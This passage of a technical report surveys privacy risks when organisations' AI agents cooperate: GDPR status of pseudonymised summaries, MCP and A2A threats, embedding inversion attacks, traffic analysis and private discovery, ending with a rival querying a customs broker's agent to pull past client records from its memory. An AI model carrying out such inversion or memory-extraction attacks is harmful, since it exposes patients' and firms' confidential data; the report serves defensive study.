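The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national authorities, applies the judgment to the GDPR in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under this approach, the summary is personal data for the insurer because the insurer has the matching table. The GDPR also gives health data extra protection.

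The specialist's position is less certain. In one EDPB example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying the patients. By this standard, the summary could be anonymous for an independent specialist. But if the specialist processes it on the insurer's behalf, it is assessed from the insurer's perspective and is personal data for the specialist too, even without a token.

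The draft also treats data as indirectly personal for an organisation that is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can identify the person. The research institute in the example never returns the data to the hospital, but the specialist replies to the insurer, which knows who the customer is. On a strict reading, the summary could therefore be personal data even for an independent specialist if the reply repeats the symptoms.

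A stable token may be enough to identify someone without a name. The EDPB gives the example of websites that send an advertising company a pseudonym for each visitor and a list of the pages visited. The company uses the pseudonyms to build profiles and select adverts. The EDPB counts this as identifying the visitors, because the company can distinguish them and treat them differently. A relay that used one token to follow a patient's insurance enquiries might also be identifying the patient. A contract that forbids re-identification would not be enough on its own, because the EDPB accepts such terms only as a complement to technical measures.

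### Proposals to change the definition

The European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (PPC Land, 2026) explains that information would not be personal for an organisation that lacks reasonably likely means of identifying the person, and would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient has such means. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the rule about later recipients contradicts the *SRB* judgment. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations. Member states have raised questions about this, according to a Council of the EU paper.

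The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, Council of the EU, 2026). They kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Their text also clarifies when a person is identifiable, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and the existing definition applies until the institutions adopt a new law.

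The result will probably matter little to the insurer, which can identify the patient under either definition. An independent specialist would benefit more from the Commission's version, because replying to the insurer would no longer be enough to make the summary count as personal data for the specialist.

### The same problem in fraud detection

The agents in Vaughan and Vaughan's study communicate through a feature of their own platform. In *Privacy Threats in MCP and A2A*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Elshout (2026) looked for privacy threats in these two open standards, using a scenario in which agents from different organisations work together to detect payment fraud. Elshout used LINDDUN, which checks each flow of data for seven kinds of threat: linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Non-repudiation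 means that someone cannot deny having done something. This is useful for security but can harm privacy because it requires lasting records.

Elshout modelled three agents, five data stores and 18 data flows, and recorded 54 threats. Eight of them get a detailed description, and Elshout attributes four of these to the design of the protocols:

- MCP's session identifier links all the tool calls in a session to the same person.
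- An agent that queries several data stores through MCP receives their full responses together, and the combined profile is more sensitive than the contents of any one store.
- A2A leaves a record of each task on both sides, which neither organisation can remove on its own.
- A2A passes the full assessment record to the receiving agent by default and has no built-in way to restrict it.

The severity of a threat depended less on the protocol than on whether data crossed an organisational boundary. Elshout also found that threats can form a chain, in which one agent assembles a profile through MCP and sends it through A2A to another organisation, whose agent re-identifies the person. Similarly, the clinic's agent in the prototype compiles a summary from local files, and the insurer can link it to a customer. In both cases, the cardholder or patient has no part in the exchange between the agents.

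The thesis identifies possible threats but does not measure how often they occur. Seven experts confirmed in interviews that the eight selected threats were realistic, but all seven worked at Avanade, the company where Elshout was an intern.

Elshout argues that one organisation cannot correct a structural property of a protocol with its own technical fix. This is convincing for the records kept on both sides, since no company can delete its partner's copy. It is less convincing for the full assessment record, because A2A lets the sender decide what to put in a message. A bank could program its agent to send only the few fields a fraud check needs, without waiting for a change to the standard.

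## Sharing embeddings instead of documents

Tokens and summaries still give the partner sentences that it can read. Some designs avoid this by keeping the text at home and sending only embeddings for matching or search. Suppose two insurers suspect that someone has reported the same accident to both of them in different words. Insurer A computes an embedding of each claim note, including "Kitchen fire at 14 Mill Lane, tenant in hospital with burns to both hands", and sends insurer B the embeddings alone. B embeds its own notes and compares each pair, usually by cosine similarity:

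$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and lower for texts that have less in common.

If insurer A shares embeddings of its notes, insurer B can use them to check guesses about what the notes say, even though a human can't read embeddings. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so the insurers have to agree on one model. B can then embed a guess with that model and compare the result with A's embeddings.

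### Guess, embed, compare, correct

In principle, B could embed every possible text and keep the one that matches. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10¹⁴³ texts of 32 tokens, far too many to try. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster method called vec2text. It uses two language models trained on millions of texts and their embeddings. The first model turns the stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text. Vec2text then embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding. The second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text. This text becomes the next guess, and the cycle can run for many rounds.

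Vec2text's first guess was never exactly right on 32-token passages from Wikipedia. After fifty rounds of correction, it had recovered 41% of the passages word for word, or 92% when it also kept several candidate texts in each round. Morris and colleagues then tried the attack on clinical notes, which were cut to 32 tokens and had invented names in place of real ones. They recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names. One reconstruction changed Rhona Arntson to Rhona Arpson but kept the detail that the infant was intubated.

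### Attacks that need less preparation

Vec2text requires training new models for each embedding model it attacks, which took Morris and colleagues up to two days on four graphics processors. ZSInvert, a method from 2025, does not need this training. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), it uses a general language model to write a rough candidate text, favouring wordings whose embeddings are closer to the target. It then paraphrases and corrects the candidate, guided by the same comparison. The attacker still needs the embedding and a way to query the model that produced it.

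ZSInvert's results may be much less precise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on embeddings with added noise. The reconstructed texts scored only about 1 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, but their embeddings were close to those of the originals, with cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.96 on two models. An attacker could therefore produce a text whose embedding closely matches the original's without recovering the address in Mill Lane.

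More recent methods relax other requirements. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs neither training nor leaked texts paired with their embeddings. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructs text without re-embedding each guess, so limiting queries to the embedding model would probably do little to stop this method.

Keeping the choice of embedding model secret is also weak protection. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model behind a search system using only the documents it returned. Their attacker sends a query, runs the same query locally with each candidate model, and eliminates every candidate that returns different documents. The query can even be a random string of letters. The method works only if the document collection is public and the candidates include the right model.

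### Commercial models in November 2026

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapts vec2text to two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and compares them with GTR-base, an older open model. It tests 800 samples in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of the claim note. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

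| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Many of the inexact reconstructions were close to the original. On BERTScore, which compares texts by the meaning of their words in context, every category of prose averaged more than 87 out of 100 on all three models, while code averaged between 47 and 68. A high BERTScore doesn't guarantee that a name or a number is right, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure those separately.

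The health-related texts were prompts that people might type into a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "surgery", so the 47.4% is not a rate for patient records. Many such prompts begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to reconstruct. A language model can predict a stock phrase without the embedding, but is much less likely to predict which disease comes next. The embeddings must therefore have supplied a good part of the information, though the study has no control condition to measure how much.

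A determined attacker could probably do better than Elaasar and Lopes, who allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time. These limits help explain why their figures for GTR-base are so far below the 92% from 2023. Elaasar and Lopes also trained each attack only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

### From one sentence to a long document

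Exact recovery becomes much harder as texts get longer. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original vec2text experiments and recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR-base, but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens (roughly 60 words) from an OpenAI model. Length isn't the only difference between these results, because the embedding models also differ. But Morris and colleagues found that exact recovery also fell for longer passages on the OpenAI model alone, from 61% to 8%.

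An attacker who fails to recover the exact wording can still learn a lot. In the 81-token test, the reconstructions scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. The score fell to 43 for biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, which came from a source not used to train the attack. Seputis and colleagues also found that vec2text works best on texts of the length it was trained for, and an attacker can choose that length.

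These results don't show what an attacker could recover from a single embedding of a 40-page contract. An embedding has the same number of values however long the text is, so it presumably loses most of the detail. But few systems would embed the whole contract at once. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that embedding models cut off text beyond a maximum length, so long documents have to be split into chunks, each with its own embedding. An attacker then has many shorter texts to target. In some systems neighbouring chunks also overlap, which gives the attacker a second chance to recover the same words. The short-text results are a fair guide to the risk if each chunk is a single clause, but they probably overstate it if each chunk is a whole page.

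Short texts can also contain secrets, such as passwords, that a language model cannot guess from meaning. Seputis and colleagues tried the attack on leaked passwords and, with one of two models, recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. An agent that embeds its notes without first removing passwords therefore risks exposing them.

### Noise and an attacker who expects it

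The simplest defence is to add random noise to each number in the embedding before sending it. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the attack's BLEU score to 13% of its former value and reduced search quality by only 2%. Seputis and colleagues saw the same pattern on five datasets. More noise soon makes the embeddings useless for search. The formal guarantee in the earlier loan agreement example required noise nearly a thousand times as strong, so noise of 0.01 does not provide meaningful differential privacy. How much it protected the text depended on how well the attacks of the time worked on noisy embeddings.

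In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published an attack that works much better on noisy embeddings. They explain that vec2text fails because the target embedding contains noise, and so does the embedding of each guess if the attacker uses the same protected service. In an embedding of 768 numbers, which usually has a length of 1, the noise has a length of about 0.28, and the difference between two such noise vectors has a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference between the two embeddings becomes too small to detect through the noise.

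Their solution is to train a denoiser, a network $h$ that estimates the clean embedding $z$ from the noisy one $y$. The attacker never sees $z$, so it isn't obvious how to tell whether the denoiser is any good. A statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate makes this possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(y) - z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h(y) - y\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\text{div}\,h(y) - d\sigma^2\right]$$

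Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $d$ is the number of values in the embedding, and $\text{div}\,h$ measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. The right-hand side doesn't contain $z$, so the attacker can train the denoiser to make it small. As a check, if the denoiser returns its input unchanged, the first term is 0 and the divergence is $d$, so the formula gives $d\sigma^2$, the average squared length of the noise.

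Although the denoiser removed less than a third of the squared error, the attack reached a BLEU score of 48.8 on GTR-base, compared with 19.2 for vec2text trained directly on noisy embeddings. This was 78% of the 62.5 that vec2text reached on clean embeddings. On a second model, GTE-base, the attack reached 31.5, or 72% of the clean score of 43.9. Wang and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise and outputs of up to 32 tokens, so longer texts may be safer.

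Insurer B would have an easier task than the attacker in the paper. It has the embedding model without any noise, so it can embed its own texts, add noise and train a denoiser on pairs of noisy and clean embeddings. It doesn't need to know exactly how much noise A used. A denoiser trained for a standard deviation of 0.01 still scored about 44 when the real value was 0.018.

### Rounding and selective noise

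Quantisation stores each number less precisely. In the 8-bit version that Seputis and colleagues tested, the defender scales the embedding so that its largest number becomes 127, rounds every number to a whole number and scales the result back. Search quality hardly changed. The attack's BLEU score fell from 63.1 to 20.7 on medical texts, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on questions from Quora, which were the shortest texts in the test. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded embeddings. This would probably work well, since rounding to 8 bits changes an embedding very little.

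Another approach is to add most of the noise to the parts of an embedding that carry sensitive information. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a method in which the data owner lists sensitive words, such as diseases or place names. SPARSE takes sentences that contain these words, makes copies without them, and learns which positions in the embedding best distinguish the two versions. It then adds more noise at those positions and less elsewhere.

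On one dataset of sentence pairs, vec2text predicted 60% of the sensitive words from unprotected embeddings. At a privacy setting of ε = 10, SPARSE reduced this to 19%, and two methods that spread noise evenly reduced it to about 22%. The usefulness score fell from 74 to 65 with SPARSE and to 61 with the other two. On clinical notes, SPARSE cut the recovery of diseases from 70% to 18% and of patients' sex from 88% to 28%. A hospital may still not accept an 18% chance of revealing a diagnosis.

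The ε in these tests also promises less than it did in the earlier calculations. Tsai and colleagues use a version of differential privacy that weakens with the distance between two embeddings:

$$P[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x, x')}\, P[M(x') \in E]$$

At ε = 10 and a distance of 1, the factor is about 22,000, so for texts that differ a lot, the evidence of protection comes from the attacks the study tried. Vec2text was not always the most dangerous of these, as a simpler attack that only predicts which words are present still found 30% of the sensitive words under SPARSE at the same setting. All three attacks in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and they do not include the new denoising attack. SPARSE also depends on the owner's list of sensitive words. Protecting one weekday partly protected the others, but unrelated words benefited much less. If insurer A lists injuries but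 forgets addresses, an attacker may still be able to recover "Mill Lane".

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions a further defence, in which users multiply all their embeddings by a secret number. Multiplying by a positive number changes an embedding's length but not its direction. If the original had a length of 1, as is common, an attacker can undo the change by scaling the embedding back to that length.

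For now, it is safest to assume that a partner who receives an embedding of a short text can read much of that text. Elaasar and Lopes recommend storing embeddings under access controls and retention rules that suit the text they came from. Insurer A could also send embeddings only for the claims it already finds suspicious, and remove names and addresses before computing the embeddings.

### Capability vectors hold much less

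The capability vectors that AgentNet uses to route tasks are also lists of numbers, but an attacker cannot turn them back into documents. An embedding model computes hundreds of numbers from one text, whereas a capability vector has one score for each kind of work, built up over many tasks. Seven scores with two decimal places contain at most 47 bits of information, enough for five characters in a standard 8-bit encoding. An embedding of 768 numbers has room for 768 characters even after rounding to 8 bits each. The wording of a loan agreement cannot be recovered from seven scores. (If a design produced its capability vectors by embedding descriptions of past projects, they would be text embeddings, with the risks that those carry.)

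The scores can still reveal a good deal about a firm's business. Suppose an engineering consultancy's score for battery safety rises from 0.20 to 0.60 in a month. Under AgentNet's update rule with β = 0.9, and if the firm shows an ability of 0.9 in each battery task, its score after $n$ tasks is

$$0.9 - 0.7 \times 0.9^n$$

This reaches 0.60 after about eight tasks. A competitor can conclude that the consultancy has moved into battery safety and estimate how much work it has done there. If only one carmaker in the region is developing batteries, the competitor can probably guess the client too. A low score can also reveal that a firm is short of experience, which a customer can use to press for a lower price.

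A detailed vector can also identify a firm that offers its services under a pseudonym. Seven scores with two decimal places have about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so two firms are unlikely to share one, and a partner who has seen the vector before may recognise it. Grading each skill only "low", "medium" or "high" would leave 2,187 combinations and hide most small changes. Updating the grades once a quarter would make it harder to connect a change with a particular client. These grades would probably still be enough to choose a suitable contractor, although a firm's improvement would take longer to show.

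## Inferring the task from encrypted traffic

Embeddings and summaries reveal something to the partner that receives them, but an outsider can also learn from the traffic, even if the partners encrypt every message from end to end. The addresses, times, directions and lengths of the messages usually remain visible. Encryption doesn't hide the lengths because it adds only a nearly constant amount of data to each message.

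Suppose a bakery group's agent buys wheat every few weeks. Each time, it asks a forecasting firm's agent for harvest estimates and gets a long report. It then exchanges two short messages with a shipping company's agent about freight rates and bids for a cargo through a grain merchant's agent. A trader who has watched the encrypted traffic during several of these purchases may recognise the next one when the long report arrives, buy the cargo first and offer it to the bakery at a higher price.

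### Recognising a workflow

Dangol also tested how well an observer can infer the task from encrypted traffic. The first test used simulated A2A workflows of eight types. Each type was a random sequence of stages that called on different skills, and each skill had typical delays and message sizes. Several agents offered each skill, so an address did not directly reveal what the client wanted. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, identified the type using only addresses, times, lengths and directions. It was right 99% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. After only the first tenth of a workflow, it was right 70% of the time.

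These figures come from a simulation that Dangol anchored to one small capture of real traffic, and simulated timings are cleaner than real ones. Dangol therefore also recorded 270 workflows run by the official A2A sample agents, which made real calls to OpenAI and Gemini models. The workflows were of nine types, each with three variants that combined different skills. The classifier identified the type correctly 67% of the time, against 11% for guessing. It needed only about the first four-tenths of a workflow to reach this accuracy, but with three-tenths it was right just 37% of the time. The recorded workflows are a better guide to the risk than the simulation, though Dangol assembled them and no real companies took part.

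The classifier could recognise only what it had been trained on. When Dangol left one variant out of training and tested the classifier on it, accuracy fell to 18%. A trader could therefore learn to spot the bakery's regular wheat purchases, but the traffic pattern alone would not show that the bakery was preparing to sue a supplier for the first time. The addresses might show this if one belonged to a law firm that handles little besides such lawsuits.

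Agent traffic isn't unusually revealing. Dangol ran the same analysis on traffic between the internal services of a large computing cluster and got 92% right, compared with 66% for agents. But the observer of a cluster is usually its operator, who already has the data, whereas traffic between cooperating agents may be visible to an internet provider or a relay that belongs to neither partner. MCP has the same weakness. In a synthetic test with five types of workflow, the classifier was right 99% of the time, even though all the traffic went to a single server address.

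### What an early guess is worth

The trader profits from recognising a wheat purchase only if there is still time to act. Dangol measures this with the "value of metadata". An attacker watches many workflows but can interfere with only a few. Let $J$ be the total value of the workflows the attacker picks. An informed attacker uses the metadata, a blind one picks at random, and an all-knowing one (the oracle) knows what each workflow is worth. Then

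$$\text{VoM} = J_{\text{inf}} - J_{\text{blind}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{J_{\text{inf}} - J_{\text{blind}}}{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{blind}}}$$

Suppose 100 workflows are running, 10 of them are wheat purchases worth one unit each, and the trader can act on 10 workflows. Picking at random would catch one purchase on average, and the oracle would catch all 10. If the trader catches seven by using the metadata, the value of metadata is 7 − 1 = 6, and the capture ratio κ is (7 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 0.67.

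On the recorded workflows, κ was 0.63 for an attacker who saw the whole workflow and 0.41 for one who saw only the first fifth. With nine equally common types, this means about 67% and 48% of the attacker's picks were right. The early figure is higher than the classifier's overall accuracy at that stage would suggest, because an attacker can pick only the workflows it is most sure of.

Dangol also staged races between live agents. In one, the attacker used the opening messages to predict which item the victim would bid for, and bid first. Over ordinary encrypted connections, the attacker won every high-value round, while a competitor that guessed won 17%. When Dangol padded the opening messages to a constant size, the attacker's share fell to 18%. Dangol designed both the agents and the auction, so the result shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would work in a real market.

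The trader earns less if other traders spot the same purchase, because they have to share the gain. Profit is also limited if a workflow's type is a poor guide to its value, since a wheat purchase can be for 50 tonnes or 50,000. In Dangol's simulation, κ was 0.86 when type fully determined value and fell to 0.01 when the two were unrelated.

### Observers at other points

Someone could also watch the bakery's traffic at other points along its route. A company may run its own research agent so that no cloud service sees its questions, but the agent still has to visit websites. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) considers an observer between such an agent and the internet, such as an internet provider or the operator of a company firewall. This observer sees the domain names of the sites but not the pages. The agents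 typically contacted 70 to 140 domains per question, which leaves a detailed trail.

Jeong and colleagues showed a language model five lists of domains with the questions that had produced them, then gave it a new list and asked it to reconstruct the question. GPT-4 scored the reconstructed questions from 0 to 1. On the main dataset, they scored 0.77 for the question's purpose and 0.735 for the kind of source it called for, but only 0.52 for its exact subject. The paper uses the first two scores to report that the attack recovers over 73% of a prompt's "functional and domain knowledge". On another dataset, the scores for purpose and source were about 0.6. Each dataset had just 20 test questions.

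Jeong and colleagues also simulated a week of research for invented people with 32 known traits each. An observer could infer 12 to 14 traits with high accuracy for most of these people, and as many as 19 for some. Health insurance, veteran status and employment status were the easiest to infer. The questions deliberately included or implied some of the traits, so real users might reveal fewer.

A hosted agent visits websites from the AI provider's servers, so the company's own internet provider never sees those visits. If the company moves the agent in-house, the AI provider no longer sees its questions, but the internet provider can see which domains the agent visits.

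An observer of the connection between a user and a hosted agent can often tell which agent it is. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a system called AgentPrint on the bursts and pauses in agents' traffic. A web search, for instance, causes one burst when the results arrive and another when the agent writes its summary. AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents a user was talking to with 86.7% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.866, a measure that balances missed and false identifications.

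Over time, the choice of agents can reveal a person's occupation. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups. AgentPrint's top three predictions included the right group for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all jobs. For 49 real participants, the figure based on their usage preferences was 69.1%. Random guessing would achieve 25% if all groups were equally likely. For the bakery, the agent's identity is probably the more sensitive fact. A competitor who could watch its connection might notice that the staff had started using an agent for patent searches.

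The third place where an observer can watch traffic is between an agent and the language model it runs on. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) includes recordings of this traffic from 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as contract analysis, bug fixing and clinical reasoning. An observer who saw only the times, sizes and directions of packets, without their addresses or any of the messages between agents, identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

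An observer who could see the traffic of only one agent identified the kind of task correctly 66.5% of the time when all the agents talked to one another, and 78% of the time when a central planner coordinated them. With up to four agents visible, accuracy rose to about 84% and 86%. When companies cooperate, each company's internet provider normally sees only the traffic of that company's agent, but that may be enough to tell what kind of task the partners are working on.

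The conditions favoured the observer, however. It was given the exact start and end of each run, had to distinguish only ten kinds of task, and had been trained on runs that used the same small model. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on teams with a central planner and tested it on teams without one, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

### Hiding the pattern

An agent can use a fresh identifier for each interaction, so that observers cannot recognise it by its address or name. It can also pad every message to the same length and send messages in batches at fixed intervals. Alternatively, it can use an existing anonymity network. Tor passes traffic through several relays so that no single relay has both the sender's and the recipient's address. A mixnet also delays messages and mixes them with dummy traffic.

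Dangol compared these methods on real connections, using six types of workflow. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

| Method | Observer's accuracy | Accuracy with fresh identifiers added | Time per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HTTPS | 99% | 92% | 0.26 s |
| Tor | 98% | 65% | 5.89 s |
| Nym, a mixnet | 97% | 73% | 8.26 s |
| Padding and batching | 100% | 32% | 1.62 s |

No single measure helps much, because the clues overlap and hiding one kind leaves the others. When Dangol gave the classifier one kind of clue at a time, it was right 100% of the time from identifiers, 84% from timing, 68% from volume and 45% from the number and order of messages. In the simulation with eight types, the observer's accuracy was still 95% with fresh identifiers alone and 99% with only padding and batching, but all three together cut it to 42%. On the recorded workflows, the same combination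 left the observer doing no better than guessing. Pouryousef and colleagues also found that padding alone would not be enough, since their classifier still identified 54% to 59% of tasks with all information about size removed.

Adding noise to embeddings protected them well until an attacker trained on noisy embeddings. Dangol tested whether padding has the same weakness by training the classifier on the protected traffic and giving it features that padding cannot erase, such as message counts. The classifier's accuracy rose only from 32% to 36%.

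The number of messages is the hardest clue to remove. Hiding it requires cover traffic, a constant stream in which dummy messages fill the gaps between real ones, so that every workflow looks the same. Combined with fresh identifiers, cover traffic reduced the observer to guessing but used 16 times as much data. Methods with less overhead barely lowered the observer's accuracy. Rounding message sizes up to the next power of two, for example, left it at 99%. For the bakery's short text messages, that much extra data may be acceptable, but the delay could be a bigger problem when its agent is bidding against others.

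The bakery may not need complete protection. In the simulation, padding, batching and fresh identifiers reduced κ to 0.12, even though the observer still named 42% of the workflows correctly. The observer could make many rough guesses from the remaining clues but was rarely sure of a particular workflow, and a trader who can afford only a few cargoes needs that certainty.

Tor and Nym did badly in this comparison partly because Dangol's observer saw the messages at the edge of the application, as a tunnel exit or a compromised coordinator would. An internet provider sees less, because these networks hide who is talking to whom, and Dangol rates mixnets as strong protection against observers in the network. This helps to explain why Jeong and colleagues call network-level protection, such as a VPN or an anonymity system, the only robust safeguard. Their attack needs domain names, which a VPN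 hides from the internet provider. But the VPN's operator can see them, and Jeong and colleagues count VPN providers among the possible observers.

Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard from 2024, sends each request through a relay that can identify the sender but not read the request, then through a gateway that can read the request but not identify the sender. The protection fails if the two share their information. The standard also leaves message sizes and timing unchanged, so the observer in Dangol's test was still right 65% of the time. Padding reduced this to 52%, and cover traffic with fresh identifiers reduced it to 30%. Dangol attributes the remaining accuracy to tiny timing differences that arose because the whole test ran on one machine.

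A research agent can also make its traffic less revealing. When Jeong and colleagues' agent used only a tenth of its usual domains, the attacker's score for inferring the question's purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61, while the quality of the agent's reports hardly changed. Running five decoy questions alongside the real one lowered the score slightly further, to 0.565, but the agent then had to research those questions too, so using fewer domains is the better first step.

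One company can do little to disguise the traffic between organisations unless its partners help, because a partly protected workflow still has a recognisable pattern. Dangol modelled a network in which only some of the organisations that provide agents adopted padding, batching and fresh identifiers. When a quarter of them were protected, the observer did as well as with no protection. It was still right 91% of the time when half were protected, and 79% when three quarters were.

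### Searching for a partner in private

None of these measures hides a search from the registry, which reads the request directly. In Dangol's simulation, a registry identified the task type 100% of the time. Dangol defines discovery privacy as a lookup that does not reveal to an untrusted registry or relay the skill requested, the partner chosen or the resulting connection.

Existing standards offer little of this protection. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches and lists no privacy option for A2A or MCP, while AGNTCY, another agent framework, has private directories. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which could let an agent prove that it has a capability without revealing the sensitive details behind it. The paper presents this as a direction for research and identifies keeping searches accurate and fast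 as the difficulty.

A more developed proposal deals with what an Agent Card reveals. Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, describe SD-Card, a version of the card whose owner can decide who sees which fields. Suppose the grain merchant's agent can sell cargoes from cancelled contracts at a discount, and the merchant wants only regular customers to know. The card would work as follows:

1. The merchant's agent registers its details with a registry.
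2. The registry adds a random value, called a salt, to the list of skills and computes a SHA-256 hash of the two together.
3. It puts the hash in the card, without the skills, and signs the card.
4. When a regular customer asks, the agent sends the card with the list and the salt.
5. The customer computes the hash again and checks that it matches the one in the card.

The salt prevents guessing, as the secret key does in the clinic's patient tokens. The signature also makes a card harder to forge, but a signed card can still contain text that is unsafe for an agent to read, as the section on malicious Agent Cards explains.

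SD-Card always shows the agent's name, description, identifier and public key. The draft's example is a "GeoSpatial Route Planner Agent" whose description mentions route planning and traffic analysis, so hiding its skills would achieve little. The sample policy for public searches also shows the names of the skills. The draft hashes the whole list of skills as one field, so the merchant cannot reveal one skill from a card without revealing the others. It would need a separate card for regular customers, which the draft allows.

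Two customers who compare the cards an agent showed them can see that they dealt with the same agent, because the draft by Nandakumar and Jennings requires the agent's identifier to stay the same on all its cards, and the identifier is always visible. Nandakumar and Jennings also write that different recipients cannot link the cards, because each card uses new salts and the registry can issue several cards to one agent, but neither measure changes or hides the identifier.

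The format does not protect the bakery's search. The bakery's agent still sends the registry the skill it wants and an access token, and in one of the draft's examples also its organisation and role. Oblivious HTTP would help. In Dangol's test, it reduced the accuracy of an observer's inferences from discovery from 100% to chance. The registry would learn that someone wants wheat, but not who. If the registry permits it, the bakery could also download the whole directory and search it on its own system.

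The draft was valid until 1 September 2026, and like all Internet-Drafts it was a work in progress rather than a standard.

### Authentication without a fixed identity

Fresh identifiers conflict with authentication, because A2A agents prove who they are with certificates, keys or accounts that belong to a fixed identity. If the bakery's agent uses a new identifier for every purchase but logs in to the same account each time, the merchant can link the purchases. If it doesn't log in, the merchant has no reason to trust it with a cargo.

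Dangol proposes tokens, similar to the existing Privacy Pass design, that prove what an agent is entitled to do without identifying it. A trade association could check the bakery's credit once and issue it a supply of tokens, each good for one bid. The merchant would accept a token as proof that the bidder can pay, and neither the merchant nor the association could connect the token with the bakery.

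This works better for requesting a price than for making a purchase. The merchant needs an address to deliver 5,000 tonnes of wheat, and needs to know whom to sue if the bakery doesn't pay. Dangol also lists deniability as a desirable property, meaning that no record can prove to a third party that a particular agent took part, but few merchants would accept an order on those terms.

However, the bakery mainly needs to hide from the trader who watches the network, and it can do this while identifying itself to the merchant. Its agent would use a fresh identifier on the connection and log in only inside the encrypted message. The merchant could still link the purchases, as any supplier can with a regular customer.

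A2A also assumes that a client has a fixed address where an agent can notify it of a task's progress. This problem is easier to solve, because a client without a fixed address can ask for updates at regular intervals.

Reputation systems raise a similar problem. AgentNet's table of successful handovers shows who worked with whom, and a registry that scores agents by monitoring all their dealings would hold the communication graph that the partners want to hide. Dangol suggests two alternatives. An agent could carry signed statements that it has completed a certain number of tasks to a certain standard, without naming the customers. Or each company could rely on its own experience with a partner, which requires no outside observer but leaves a new supplier without a track record to show.

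## Questioning a partner's agent until it reveals its memory or design

A partner can ask an agent for private information, and hiding traffic from outsiders does not prevent this. Suppose a customs broker runs an agent for several importers. An importer's agent describes a shipment, and the broker's agent finds the tariff code, calculates the duty and returns a draft declaration. The broker keeps all past requests on its own servers, including one to classify 40,000 bicycle helmets from a supplier in Hanoi, at €6.10 each, arriving in Rotterdam on 3 March. A rival helmet importer that wants to know this price can question the broker's agent instead of breaking into the servers, because the agent consults its memory of past requests every time it handles a new one.

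### How a request brings up old records

For each new request $q$, an agent retrieves the $k$ most similar entries from its long-term memory $M$, written $\mathcal{E}(q, M)$, and gives them to the language model as examples. The model's full input determines the agent's next action $s$:

$$s = \text{LLM}\big(C \,\|\, \mathcal{E}(q, M) \,\|\, q\big)$$

Here $C$ is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the agent. The model receives all three parts as one text and can repeat any of it. If the rival asks about helmets, the Hanoi order will probably be among the $k$ entries, and the rival only has to get the agent to include it in the answer.

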